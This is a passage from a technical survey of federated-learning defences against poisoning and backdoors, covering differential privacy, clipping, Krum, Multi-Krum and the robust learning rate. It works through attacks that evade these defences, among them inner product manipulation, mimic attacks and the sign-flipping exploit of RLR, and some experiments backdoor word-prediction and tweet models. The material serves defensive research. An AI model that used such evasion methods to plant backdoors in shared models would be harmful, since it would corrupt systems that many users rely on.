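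The bound covers the worst possible attack on any training procedure with the same ε. Real attacks may do much less, and may fail even when the bound is uninformative. But a server operator who cites differential privacy as a guarantee against poisoning needs both a small ε and very few attackers.

### Certificates and when they are vacuous

Xie and colleagues turned group privacy into certificates for individual predictions. Because the noise makes training random, they work with a model's confidence averaged over many training runs. For a given input, let F_A be the average confidence in the top class and F_B that in the runner-up, both without attackers. They proved that the top class stays the same for any number of malicious clients k below

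K = (1/2ε) · ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

The 2 is there because attackers can lower F_A and raise F_B at the same time. With δ = 0.0029, as in the image experiments, and confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, K is 1.7 at ε = 0.63, so the certificate covers one attacker. At ε = 3, K is 0.37 and it covers none. At ε = 0.1, K would be 9.9, but stronger noise also lowers the model's confidence. If the confidences fell to 0.6 and 0.4, K would drop to 1.9. The best ε is therefore somewhere in the middle.

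The experiments support this. On the easiest task, telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, 200 clients held similar data and 20 took part in each round. The certificates covered the most malicious clients, about four, at ε ≈ 0.63, where clean accuracy was 97%. The formula allows little more at that ε, because δ limits K to 4.5 even when F_A = 1 and F_B = 0. The best ε was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and 0.22 for classifying tweets as positive or negative. When Xie and colleagues split the images more unevenly among the clients, the models became less confident and the certificates covered fewer attackers.

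A certificate for four clients in 200 is somewhat useful to a small federation with a simple task. For most other purposes the certificates are vacuous, because ε is above 1 or attackers control more than a few clients. They also apply to the average prediction of many models, so a single training run may do worse. To estimate that average, Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each setting, and releasing all of them would multiply the privacy loss by up to 1,000. They computed these certificates on clean test images. The theorem also covers images with a backdoor trigger, but a server would have to know the trigger to check those images.

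A second theorem sets a lower bound on the attacker's loss, which is the model's average error on the task the attacker wants it to learn. Ignoring δ, k attackers can reduce this loss to no less than e^(−kε) times its value under honest training. With ε = 0.63 and three attackers, the loss is at least 15% of its value under honest training. A smaller ε always strengthens this bound, but the added noise may make the model bad at its main task even if it resists the backdoor.

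### What the noise costs

Ozdayi and colleagues varied the clipping threshold and the noise together on Fashion-MNIST, with similar data on every client and 10% of clients planting the plus-sign backdoor. They added noise with standard deviation σM to each parameter of the average, so their σ corresponds to z/n. Over d parameters, this noise has a typical length of σM√d. The lengths in the table are calculated from this formula for the model's roughly 1.2 million parameters and do not appear in the paper.

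| M | σ | Length of the noise (calculated) | Clean accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 4 | 93.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 11 | 91.2% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 22 | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 0.005 | 33 | 85.7% | 92.3% |

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes from the noise. FedAvg reached 93.5% accuracy without an attack and 93.4% with one, and clipping alone at M = 2, 4 or 6 gave 93.3% or 93.4%. The strongest noise lowered accuracy by almost 8 percentage points, but the backdoor still worked on more than nine in ten images.

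Honest updates in this experiment had a length of about 6, so in the last row the noise was more than five times as long as a typical update. The model could still learn because the noise was spread over 1.2 million directions, with a standard deviation of σM = 0.03 in each. The low noise per direction helps an attack concentrated in a few directions as much as it helps honest learning. If 10% of the clients push the same way with updates of length 6, they move the average by 0.6, which is 20 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Changing M does not alter this ratio, because the largest possible push and the noise are both proportional to M.

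Some other triggers were less robust. At σ = 0.005, the success rate of a small square fell from about 95% to between 25% and 43%, and that of an Apple logo fell from about 90% to between 20% and 55%. A copyright sign stayed above 93%. A defender who tested only the square could easily conclude that noise works. The paper does not explain why the triggers differ.

On the EMNIST digits, where the clients' data differed and the thresholds were lower, the same σ gave noise with a norm of at most about 5.5. The noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points compared with clipping alone, and attacks using the plus sign, copyright sign and Apple logo all still succeeded more than 99% of the time. With about 34 clients in a round, σ = 0.005 corresponds to z = 0.17, which is still much too little noise for privacy.

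### Tests of the three variants against backdoors

Naseri and colleagues compared clipping with all three kinds of differential privacy. For EMNIST they used 2,400 clients with 100 images each, and 24 clients took part in each of 300 rounds. One of the 24 was always an attacker, who turned the bottom-right pixel of its images white and labelled them 0. The results are averages over five runs:

| Defence | Clean accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
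|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Clipping, M = 5 | about 90% | 37% |
| Clipping, M = 3 | about 90% | 7% |
| Weak: M = 5 plus noise | about 90% | 16% |
| Local, ε = 7.5 | 82% | 47% |
| Local, ε = 3 | 62% or 69% | 10% |
| Central, ε = 8 | 83% | 38% |
| Central, ε = 3 | 78% | 6% |

(The paper gives both figures for the accuracy of the local variant at ε = 3.)

Naseri and colleagues conclude that central and local differential privacy stop backdoors better than clipping or weak differential privacy. For EMNIST, that conclusion depends on comparing the two with clipping at M = 5. Clipping at M = 3 reduced the attack's success rate to 7%, almost as low as central differential privacy at ε = 3, and kept about 12 points more accuracy. If the only goal is to stop this attack, lowering M is the better choice. Adding noise makes sense if the clients also need privacy, which clipping alone does not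 provide.

The results also show that ε is a poor guide to protection against backdoors. Weak differential privacy, whose ε is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, held the attack to 16%, while the attack reached 38% under central differential privacy at ε = 8. ε depends on the number of rounds and the sampling rate as well as on the noise, whereas the backdoor is limited by the clipping and noise actually applied.

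The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, where the attacker wanted the model to classify red cars as cats. Central differential privacy at ε = 2.8 reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 8% and accuracy from 84% to 78%. On tweets, central differential privacy at ε = 2.2 reduced the success rate from 95% to 15%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, hardly better than guessing between positive and negative. In a word-prediction test with 51,548 Reddit users, about ten of whom took part in each round, 39% to 50% of the backdoor completions still succeeded under central differential privacy at ε = 1.2. Accuracy fell from 19% to 16%. The paper calls this loss very small, although it is about one in six of the correct predictions. All of these figures come from runs under attack, so they do not show exactly how much accuracy the defence loses when there is no attack.

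The protection weakened with more attackers but did not disappear. In a version of the EMNIST test where all 100 clients took part in every round and ten were malicious, central differential privacy at ε = 3 reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 20%, and accuracy from 98% to 82%. Group privacy guarantees no protection here, because with k = 10 attackers the factor e^(kε) is e³⁰, which is too large to be a useful bound. The protection came from the clipping and noise, and a better attack might have succeeded despite them.

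Another weakness of the local variant is that malicious clients can skip the noise. When they did, the backdoor worked better than with no defence, because noise and clipping held back the honest clients' training while the attackers trained without restriction. Attackers who add the noise may also benefit. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that noise added by clients can hide malicious updates from other defences that look for unusual ones.

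"How to Backdoor Federated Learning", which introduced the racing-stripe backdoor, had already tested central clipping and noise in 2018, on word prediction with 1,000 participants per round. The attack remained effective when at least 5% of the participants in a round were malicious. Tight clipping and strong noise could stop it, but they also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text. Clipping limited the attack more than noise did, because a strong backdoor needed a large update. At a clipping threshold of 15, five of the ten backdoor sentences tested needed updates larger than the threshold allowed.

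### More clients, rare groups and unequal data

The surest way to reduce the accuracy lost to noise is to have more clients in each round. With n clients, the noise in the average is zM/n, so doubling n halves it, while the average honest update stays about the same. For the Fashion-MNIST model with M = 6 and z = 1, the noise has a length of about 6,570/n. A server would need 200 clients per round to reduce it to 33, where accuracy was 85.7%, and 1,500 to reduce it to 4, where little accuracy was lost. With ten hospitals as clients, the noise would have a length of 657 in every round, about 100 times the length of an honest update.

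The gain is somewhat smaller if the total number of clients is fixed. Each client then takes part more often, so random sampling adds less privacy and z has to rise to keep the same ε. The same z does more harm to larger models, because the length of the noise grows with the square root of d and M does not shrink to compensate.

Clients with unusual data lose the most accuracy. Suppose 100 clients take part in a round with z = 1, so the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of 0.01M. If 60 clients share a feature and each pushes the model towards learning it by M/2, the average moves by 0.3M, or 30 standard deviations of the noise. Two clients who write in a rare dialect and push equally hard move the average by 0.01M, which is only one standard deviation. If they take part in every round, their updates add up faster than the noise, so the model can eventually learn the dialect.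 But more rounds use up more of the privacy budget, and if the two clients take part only occasionally, the model may never learn it.

Better engineering cannot entirely remove this conflict, because the group privacy bound applies to every group of k clients, whether they are planting a backdoor or teaching the model their dialect. Limiting the influence of any k clients therefore also limits what the model can learn from k honest ones.

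The server also needs a larger M when clients differ from one another. In the three-client example from the previous section, the server reached the clients' mean with M = 2 but settled 0.5 away from it with M = 1. With z = 1, the noise in that example has a standard deviation of M/3, which is 0.33 at M = 1 and 0.67 at M = 2. Raising M from 1 to 2 therefore removes the bias against the client that differs from the other two, but doubles the noise for all three.

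Few experiments isolate this effect. *CERBERUS* (Naseri, Shen and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict security events on the networks of many organisations, and split the data among them in three ways, from moderately uneven to one type of event per organisation. With 1% of the organisations malicious in each case, central differential privacy at ε = 3.8 reduced accuracy from 73% to 55% for the most even split, from 69% to 52% for the middle one and from 63% to 48% for the most uneven. Accuracy fell by about a quarter each time, so the relative loss did not rise as the data became more uneven. However, the number of organisations also fell from about 3,700 to 700 across the three splits, and all the figures are averages, which could hide larger losses for some organisations.

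Clipping without noise reduced accuracy less in all three cases, by between 5 and 10 points, but left the backdoor more effective. For the most uneven split, the backdoor's accuracy was 89% with no defence, 59% with clipping, 55% with weak differential privacy and 48% with central differential privacy.

### Google's keyboard

Google's phone keyboard has the large number of clients that training with noise requires. In 2022 Google announced a Spanish next-word model trained using DP-FTRL with ε = 8.9 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round, and each phone could take part at most once every 24 hours. Google reported that the model was better than its predecessor, which was trained using DP-FedAvg and had no meaningful formal guarantee. Since both models were trained with noise, the comparison does not show how much the noise reduced accuracy.

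In February 2024 Google reported more than 30 keyboard models with differential privacy, at values of ε from 0.994 to 13.69 and the same δ. These values give very different guarantees against poisoning. At ε = 8.9, a single client could in principle make an outcome about 7,300 times as likely. At ε = 0.994, the factor is 2.7 for one client but about 21,000 for ten. An attacker who can alter the software on one phone can probably alter it on ten.

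The keyboard's practical protection comes mainly from clipping and the large number of phones in each round. In a round of 6,500 phones, one phone can move the average by at most M/6,500, and ten together by M/650. The daily limit kept each phone to about six contributions at most in the Spanish run. An attacker would therefore need many phones to plant a backdoor, even one that honest users' typing does not correct.

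## Krum and Multi-Krum: selecting updates by distance

Under clipping and noise, every client keeps some influence on the model, and an attacker who takes part in many rounds can build on it. Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, removes all influence from clients whose updates lie far from the rest. The server compares the updates with one another, selects the one with the closest neighbours and discards the others. Honest clients with unusual data also send updates that lie far from the rest, so Krum can discard them too.

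### Two rejected rules, and Krum

Blanchard and colleagues rejected two simpler rules before settling on Krum. One of these selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, which is always the update nearest the mean. In the seven-client example, the attacker's 10 pulls the mean to 1.71, so the server would select 1.2. A lone attacker does little harm here, but two attackers can control the result. Suppose a second malicious client joins, making eight clients in total. One attacker sends -37 to move the mean, and the other sends -5, the value they want selected. The mean of all eight updates is then exactly -5, so the server selects -5.

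The other rejected rule compares every group of n − f updates and keeps the one with the smallest diameter, the distance between its two most distant members. With seven clients and f = 1, there are seven groups, and the rule keeps the six honest updates. With 100 clients and f = 25, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ groups, far too many to check.

Krum uses the sum of squared distances, which is cheap to compute, but leaves out the most distant updates. For each client i, the server finds the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ and adds up the squared distances to them:

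s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours j

It then moves the model by the update with the lowest score. With the eight clients above and f = 2, each score covers four neighbours. No honest update has -37 or -5 among its four nearest, so the two attackers no longer affect the honest scores. The update -5 scores 101, and Krum selects 0.9, which scores 3.75.

Krum requires n > 2f + 2, which guarantees that at least one of an update's n − f − 2 neighbours is honest even if f of them are Byzantine. With seven clients, f can be at most 2, and with ten it can be at most 3. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that counts one more neighbour, n − f − 1, and tolerates any f below n/2.

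The server has to compute the distance between every pair of the n updates, each with d entries, and sort the results, which takes time of order n²(d + log n). A round with 100 clients requires 4,950 distances, and a production round with 5,000 requires about 12.5 million.

### The seven scores

In the seven-client example with f = 1, each score covers the four nearest neighbours.

| Update | Four nearest updates | Score |
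|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, -1.0 | 3.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, -1.0 | 4.06 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, -1.0 | 4.47 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, -1.0 | 4.98 |
| -1.0 | -1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 12.06 |
| -1.2 | -1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 14.58 |
| 10 (attacker) | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 320.46 |

Krum outputs 0.9, and would still do so if the attacker sent -37 or a million. But the two minority clients also have almost no influence. They affect the result only because each majority client needs a fourth neighbour, and 0.9 is the closest of the four majority updates to -1.0. The output differs from the honest mean of 0.33 by 0.57, which is better than FedAvg's error of 1.38 under attack but worse than the 0.12 from clipping at M = 1.2.

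### Averaging several selected updates

Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4 it returns 1.05, the mean of the majority. With m = 5 it also includes the update of -1.0 and returns 0.64. With m = 6 it returns 0.33, which is the honest mean, but this requires the server to know that exactly one client is malicious and the attacker to send a conspicuous update.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed selecting one update with Krum, removing it and repeating until m were selected, which multiplies the computation by m. They also suggested the faster version that scores the updates only once, but left open whether it was resilient. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) proved in *AGGREGATHOR* that it is resilient for any m up to n − f − 2. That limit is 4 in the example, so the proof covers the result of 1.05 but not the 0.33. They also built Multi-Krum into the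 machine-learning software TensorFlow and measured an overhead of 19% over the unmodified version when no client was malicious.

### The resilience theorem

Suppose the honest updates are independent draws from a single distribution. Let g be its mean, which is the update that the full data would produce, and let ρ be the spread, the root-mean-square distance of an honest update from g. The f Byzantine clients may know every honest update and may work together. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if n > 2f + 2 and η · ρ < ‖g‖, then the expected output of Krum lies within η · ρ of g, where

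η = √( 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] )

The expected output is then closer to g than the zero vector is, so on average the model moves in a useful direction. The definition of resilience also bounds the output's second, third and fourth moments, which limits how erratic the output can be.

For n = 10 and f = 1, the expression in square brackets is 9 + 15/6 = 11.5, so η = √23, or about 4.8. The spread of honest updates must therefore be less than about 21% of the gradient's length. With f = 3, the limit falls to 11%. For 100 clients with f = 10, η is about 21 and the limit is below 5%. The condition becomes stricter as the federation grows, even though more clients make an ordinary average more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller η would suffice. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021)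 still used the same constant.

The hard part of the proof is the case where Krum selects a Byzantine update. That update must score at least as well as every honest one. Each honest update has f + 1 other updates outside its neighbours. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as any Byzantine neighbour. The distances between honest updates therefore limit every honest score, and so limit how far the selected Byzantine update can be from the honest ones.

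Clients that all draw from the same data can meet the condition by using more examples for each update, because averaging over b examples divides the spread by √b. If the spread for a single example is ten times the gradient's length, ten clients with f = 1 would each need about 2,300 examples per update. But the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, and the spread usually shrinks much less. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence result as showing only that training reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most ηρ, inside which Byzantine clients can use the noise to steer the model.

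### Unequal data and many parameters

Federated data violates the theorem's main assumption. In the seven-client example, the six honest updates have a mean of 0.33 and a spread of 1.02. With n = 7 and f = 1, η is 4.2, so the theorem requires a mean of at least 4.3, about 13 times the actual value. Even with a mean that large, the theorem would not strictly apply, because the six clients do not draw from one distribution.

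Larger batches do not help here, because they reduce only the differences that come from each client's random choice of examples, not those that come from the clients' data. A client that has only 7s will send an update for 7s however many of them it uses. Karimireddy and colleagues make the same point about robust rules in general when classes are split between workers. FedAvg spreads the updates further, because its clients train for many steps before they report, and their models drift apart.

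If chance moves each of d parameters by σ, the spread is σ√d, so parameters that contribute noise but little signal make the condition harder to meet. Distance also becomes a poor way to tell honest updates from malicious ones. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each honest update deviates from the mean by 0.01 in every parameter, independently. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 200. If an attacker sends the honest mean with one parameter shifted by 9, that update is at a squared distance of about 181 from every honest update. Krum would select it over any honest update, although one of its parameters is wrong by 900 times the normal deviation.

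Damaskinos and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong resilience. A weakly resilient rule such as Krum or Multi-Krum converges, but an attacker may be able to make it converge to a poor model. A strongly resilient rule also keeps each parameter close to its value in some honest update. For strong resilience they use Bulyan, which takes the updates that Multi-Krum selects and, for each parameter, averages only the values near the median. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients, and its overhead was 43%, compared with 19% for Multi-Krum.

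### Where the benign cost comes from

Even without an attacker, Krum loses accuracy for two reasons that call for different remedies. The first is noise. Averaging 20 similar honest updates reduces their random error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, but Krum uses only one update and so loses nearly all of this benefit. Larger batches and Multi-Krum both reduce the noise. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that a version of Bulyan built on Multi-Krum can learn at (n − f)/n of the speed of averaging, which is 90% with 100 clients and f = 10.

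The other reason is bias, which more rounds and more examples do not correct because Krum favours the largest group of similar clients in every round. In the three-client example used for norm bounding, the clients' best values of w were 1, 1 and -2. With f = 0, Krum moves w to 1 in a single step and leaves it there, which is also where clipping would end up as its threshold approached zero.

If the server guards against one attacker but receives updates only from the six honest clients of the running example, each score covers three neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score, so Krum misses the honest mean by at least 0.67. Multi-Krum with m = n − f = 5 discards the -1.2 and returns 0.64, an error of 0.31. Whenever m = n − f, the server discards f honest updates in every attack-free round, usually from the same unusual clients.

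*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the original paper, added experiments on handwritten digits and a small spam dataset. In the main comparison, honest workers computed each update from only three examples. In the reviews that NIPS published, one referee wrote that Krum without attackers "lags far behind simple averaging" and was useful only when a third of the workers were Byzantine. Another noted that the test of larger batches stopped after 500 rounds, which at 100 examples per batch is less than one pass through the digits. Three examples give a very noisy gradient, so noise probably explains much of the gap between Krum and averaging, and the referees' comparison overstates what Krum would lose with larger batches.

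The test by Karimireddy and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. Without attackers, Krum lost under 1 point of accuracy there with identically distributed data and nearly 9 with unequal data, so about eight of those points come from the differences between clients. Krum's accuracy on the unequal data also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.75 points against 0.02 for averaging. Two related rules lost even more accuracy, with the geometric median falling to 82.6% and the median of each parameter to 80.4%. Centred clipping stayed at 98.8%. Bias towards the majority is therefore common among rules based on finding a typical update, but a rule that limits each update's distance from a reference point can avoid it.

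### Attacks within the honest spread

Krum rejects updates that are far from the others, so an attacker has to stay close. How much harm it can still do depends on how far apart the honest clients are. In the seven-client example, suppose the attacker sends 2.9 instead of 10. Its update is then 1.85 from the centre of the majority, closer than the honest update of -1.2, which is 2.25 away. The attacker also has a lower score, 13.74 against 14.58. Multi-Krum with m = 6 therefore keeps the attacker, discards the honest client and returns 1.02 instead of 0.33. Krum still selects an honest update, but it selects 1.2 instead of 0.9 because the attacker has replaced the minority as the majority's fourth neighbour.

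In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) broke both Krum and the median of each parameter with inner product manipulation. The attacker tries to make the server's step point against the true gradient g, so that training makes the model worse. The step does not have to be large. Suppose the malicious update is −εg, a short vector opposite to g. Its average squared distance from an honest update is (1 + ε)²‖g‖² + ρ², while the average squared distance between two honest updates is 2ρ². Once ρ exceeds (1 + ε)‖g‖, the malicious update is closer on average to the honest updates than they are to each other. Several attackers who send the same vector lower their scores further, because they count as one another's neighbours at distance zero. The theorem's condition rules this out by keeping ρ well below ‖g‖, but the condition can easily fail when data are unequal or late in training.

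In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, all the attackers copy the update of one honest client. No test of a single round's updates can tell the copies from the original, and the copies make that client look more typical than it is. Suppose ten honest clients send +1 and ten send -1, so the honest mean is 0, and five attackers copy a client that sends -1. With f = 5, each update's score covers its 18 nearest neighbours. The -1 updates score 16 and the +1 updates score 36, so Krum returns -1 in every round, while FedAvg returns -0.2.

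With 25 workers, five of them mimics, and different data on each honest worker, plain averaging without a defence reached 92.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, while Krum reached 37.3%. Krum reached 90.4% when the data were identically distributed, so the attack depends almost entirely on heterogeneity. Karimireddy and colleagues propose averaging the updates in small random groups before applying Krum, which makes its inputs more alike.

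### Choosing f

The server has to set f without knowing how many attackers there are. If it samples clients at random, the number of attackers also changes from round to round. Suppose 10% of a large population is malicious and 30 clients take part in each round. The average round contains three attackers, but about 7% of rounds contain more than five, which would violate the theorem's assumptions if f = 5. With f = 10, this would happen in roughly one round in 10,000, and the condition n > 2f + 2 allows f to be as high as 13.

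Setting f too high also has drawbacks. Multi-Krum with m = n − f and f = 10 discards a third of the 30 updates in every round, and on average at least seven of those ten are honest. Krum keeps only one update for any f, but a higher f makes it favour the densest group more strongly because each score counts fewer neighbours. In the seven-client example with f = 2, each score covers three neighbours, so the majority clients' scores no longer have to include a neighbour from the minority. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score, and the error rises from 0.57 to at least 0.67.

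A NIPS referee objected that the Multi-Krum experiments set m to the exact number of honest workers, which a real server could not know. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest choosing the assumed share of attackers according to how difficult an attack should be. A server that expects few attackers can assume a share of 5% to 10%, which they think gives some robustness with almost no effect on convergence. This advice suits rules whose error shrinks as the assumed share falls, which excludes Krum because it uses a single update even at f = 0.

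### Bounds on Multi-Krum's robustness

Multi-Krum has largely replaced Krum in practice, but for years nobody had worked out whether it is more robust, or by how much. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, address this with a robustness coefficient κ*, the smallest κ for which a rule is (f, κ)-robust in the sense used earlier for adaptive robust clipping. In the worst case, the rule's output differs from the honest mean by √κ* times the spread of the honest updates. A lower κ* also gives a better guarantee for the final model.

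Bareilles and colleagues call their result the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which is true only for this measure. Damaskinos and colleagues had already proved weak resilience for m up to n − f − 2, and the 2022 variant that counts one more neighbour had a proof for a related measure and any m up to n − f. Bareilles and colleagues use the same neighbour count as that variant and add explicit upper and lower bounds on κ*.

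For Krum, κ* is at most 5.83 · (n − f)/(n − 2f), slightly better than the earlier factor of 6. For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, it is at most

(n − f)/(n − 2f) · ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )²

and at least 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f. Krum's lower limit is (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n. Applied to 100 clients, the formulas give these ranges:

| Assumed attackers f | κ* of Krum | κ* of Multi-Krum, m = n − f |
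|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 to 5.9 | 0.04 to 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| 30 | 2.3 to 10.2 | 3.0 to 7.8 |

Krum's coefficient stays near 1 or above even with a single attacker, so its output can miss the honest mean by about a full spread no matter how many clients take part. This lower limit comes from an example in which slightly more than half the updates are 0 and the rest are 1. Krum returns 0, just as it returned +1 or -1 in the earlier example of two nearly equal groups.

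The lower limit for Multi-Krum comes from an example much like the one in which the attacker sends 2.9. With ten clients and f = 1, eight honest clients send 0, one honest client sends -1, and the attacker sends 0.99. The attacker's 0.99 is slightly closer to the majority than the honest -1 is, so Multi-Krum keeps the 0.99 and discards the -1. The output is 0.11 while the honest mean is -0.11, because the attacker's update has replaced the minority client's and pulls the average in the opposite direction.

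The ranges for the two rules overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is always more robust. Multi-Krum's upper limit is also loose when f is small. With f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is plain averaging and its true coefficient is 0, but the formula gives 1. For small f, the upper limit improves on Krum's only when m exceeds about 17% of the clients. A server that averages only a few updates therefore gets no better guarantee than Krum's, though averaging still reduces the noise. At f = 30 the advantage is much smaller, because so many attackers' updates can fit within the spread of the honest ones.

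### A federation of four aircraft operators

A single attacker matters most in a small federation, where Krum also has the fewest updates to compare. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, simulated four operators that train a model on NASA's simulated turbofan data to predict how long an engine will last before it fails. All the engines flew under the same operating conditions, but some operators' engines had one type of fault and others' had two. Even when all four operators were honest, FedAvg was hardly better than each operator training alone on its 50 engines.

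Mitra and colleagues tested FedAvg and three robust rules (Krum with f = 1, and the trimmed mean and median of each parameter) against five attacks, repeating the runs with different random seeds. In the most dangerous attack, certain sensor values hid an imminent failure. Under FedAvg this backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. Krum reduced the success rate about tenfold. An attack that scaled up the malicious update was far easier to notice, because with no defence it drove the prediction error to about 84 in every run. When two of the four operators colluded, only Krum still resisted the attack, while the trimmed mean and median failed as badly as FedAvg.

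The theorem cannot explain Krum's success here, because four clients do not satisfy n > 2f + 2 for f = 1, and the two colluding attackers exceed f anyway. With n = 4 and f = 1, the original score uses only the distance to the nearest other update. Two attackers who sent identical updates would each score zero, and Krum would select one of them unless two honest updates were also identical. Krum's success therefore depended on how these particular attackers behaved. Mitra and colleagues caution that Krum would probably not withstand an attacker who alters only a few critical layers. They cite an attack of this kind by Foroughi and colleagues (2026), which got past Multi-Krum with a success rate of up to 97%.

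Krum also bases each round's update to this federation's model on a single operator. If that operator's engines have only one type of fault, the model learns nothing about the other type in that round. Mitra and colleagues reduced the problem by applying Krum only to the shared part of the network and letting each operator train its own output layers. The backdoor then succeeded 2.8% of the time, and the defence reduced accuracy slightly. Without Krum, separate output layers gave no protection, because the attack worked through the shared part.

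## The robust learning rate: reversing the step where signs disagree

Krum compares whole updates, so an attacker who alters only a few parameters can submit an update close enough to the honest ones to be selected. The robust learning rate (RLR) of Ozdayi and colleagues treats each parameter separately. The server counts how many updates would raise the parameter and how many would lower it. If neither side has a clear majority, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update.

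### Voting on signs

Counting signs began as a way to speed up training. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, had many machines train one model together, each sending a server only the sign of every entry in its gradient. A sign takes one bit, while a full entry usually takes 32. The server held a majority vote for each parameter, and the parameter then moved by a fixed amount in the winning direction. With 15 cloud machines, this cut the time to train an image classifier on the ImageNet photo collection by 25%, but the classifier did slightly worse on new images.

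Majority voting also limits the power of any one machine, because the size of an entry doesn't affect its vote. In the seven-client example, five updates are positive and two are negative, so the server raises the parameter by the same amount whether the attacker sends 10 or a million. Bernstein and colleagues proved that training converges as long as fewer than half the machines are adversarial. If the adversarial share is a, the noise term in the convergence bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2a), which is 1.25 at 10% and 5 at 40%.

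The adversaries in this proof are fairly weak. Each can only multiply the entries of its own gradient by numbers it chose before seeing that gradient. This covers a machine that reverses, randomises or enlarges its gradient, but not one that computes a gradient for a backdoor. The proof also shows only that training reaches a point where the gradient vanishes, and a model with a backdoor can be at such a point.

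Another assumption, which matters more for federated learning, is that the noise in each gradient entry is symmetric around its mean, with a single peak. Bernstein and colleagues give the counterexample of an entry that equals 50 one time in ten and -1 the rest of the time. Its mean is 4.1, but nine votes in ten are negative. When they measured the noise in an image network, it was close to symmetric, but every batch came from the same data. A federation in which nine clients hold similar data and the tenth holds something quite different could easily resemble the counterexample.

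### The rule and its threshold

RLR uses the votes only to decide whether to reverse the step, and takes the size of the step from the average update as before. For parameter i, the server learning rate becomes

ηᵢ = η if |Σ sgn(Δₖ,ᵢ)| ≥ θ, and −η otherwise

where the sum runs over the clients in the round and θ is the voting threshold. With ten clients and θ = 4, the server takes a normal step only if at least seven updates have the same sign. Every client has one vote, even if the server weights the average by dataset size. The rule needs no distances between clients, and it works with other ways of combining updates as well as with FedAvg.

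The vote measures agreement between clients, but it does not make the server step in the majority's direction. Suppose nine honest clients send -1 and an attacker sends 50. The sign sum is -8, whose magnitude exceeds the threshold θ = 4, so the server takes the average step of +4.1. The parameter rises even though nine of the ten clients voted for it to fall. RLR on its own gives no protection against a single oversized update. It is suited to defending against attacks such as the plus-sign backdoor, which does not need an oversized update.

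### Why reverse the step instead of skipping it

Ozdayi and colleagues reasoned that honest and malicious clients pull the model towards different weights, so the signs of their updates should conflict on at least some of the parameters that carry a backdoor. Suppose raising a certain parameter strengthens the link between a plus-shaped trigger and the label 7. Nine honest clients have no reason to change it much, and by chance five send 0.1 and four send -0.1. One attacker sends 1. The average is 0.11, so FedAvg strengthens the backdoor. The signs sum to only 2, which is below RLR's threshold of θ = 4, so RLR moves the parameter by -0.11 instead.

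Setting the step to zero would leave the parameter where it was, so the backdoor would stop growing but any progress from earlier rounds would remain. The attackers might have made that progress before the server switched the defence on, or in a round where they happened to have enough votes. Reversing the step removes some of that progress each time the vote fails, because the server tries to increase the loss along the contested parameters instead of reducing it.

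This works only if the attacker dominates the average on those parameters. If honest clients dominate it, the server undoes what they have learned.

### The seven clients again

In the seven-client example with θ = 4, five positive signs and two negative ones give a sum of 3. This is below the threshold, so the server reverses FedAvg's step from 1.71 to -1.71. The honest mean is 0.33, so the error rises from 1.38 to 2.05.

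The server would also reverse the step if the attacker were absent. Four positive signs and two negative ones give a sum of 2, so the model moves by -0.33 instead of the honest clients' average of +0.33. Lowering θ to 3 is worse in one respect, because the attacker's sign brings the sum up to 3 and the server accepts the step of 1.71. It still reverses the honest step when the attacker is absent. The server applies the six honest clients' step without reversing it only if θ is 2 or less.

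An attacker who can predict the reversal can exploit it. Whatever the seventh client sends, the sign sum is at most 3, so at θ = 4 the server always reverses the step. To move the model by -5, the attacker sends 33, which makes the average +5. The attacker therefore controls the step as completely as under FedAvg. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, developed a "flipping attack" to exploit this weakness in RLR.

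### Honest disagreement over many rounds

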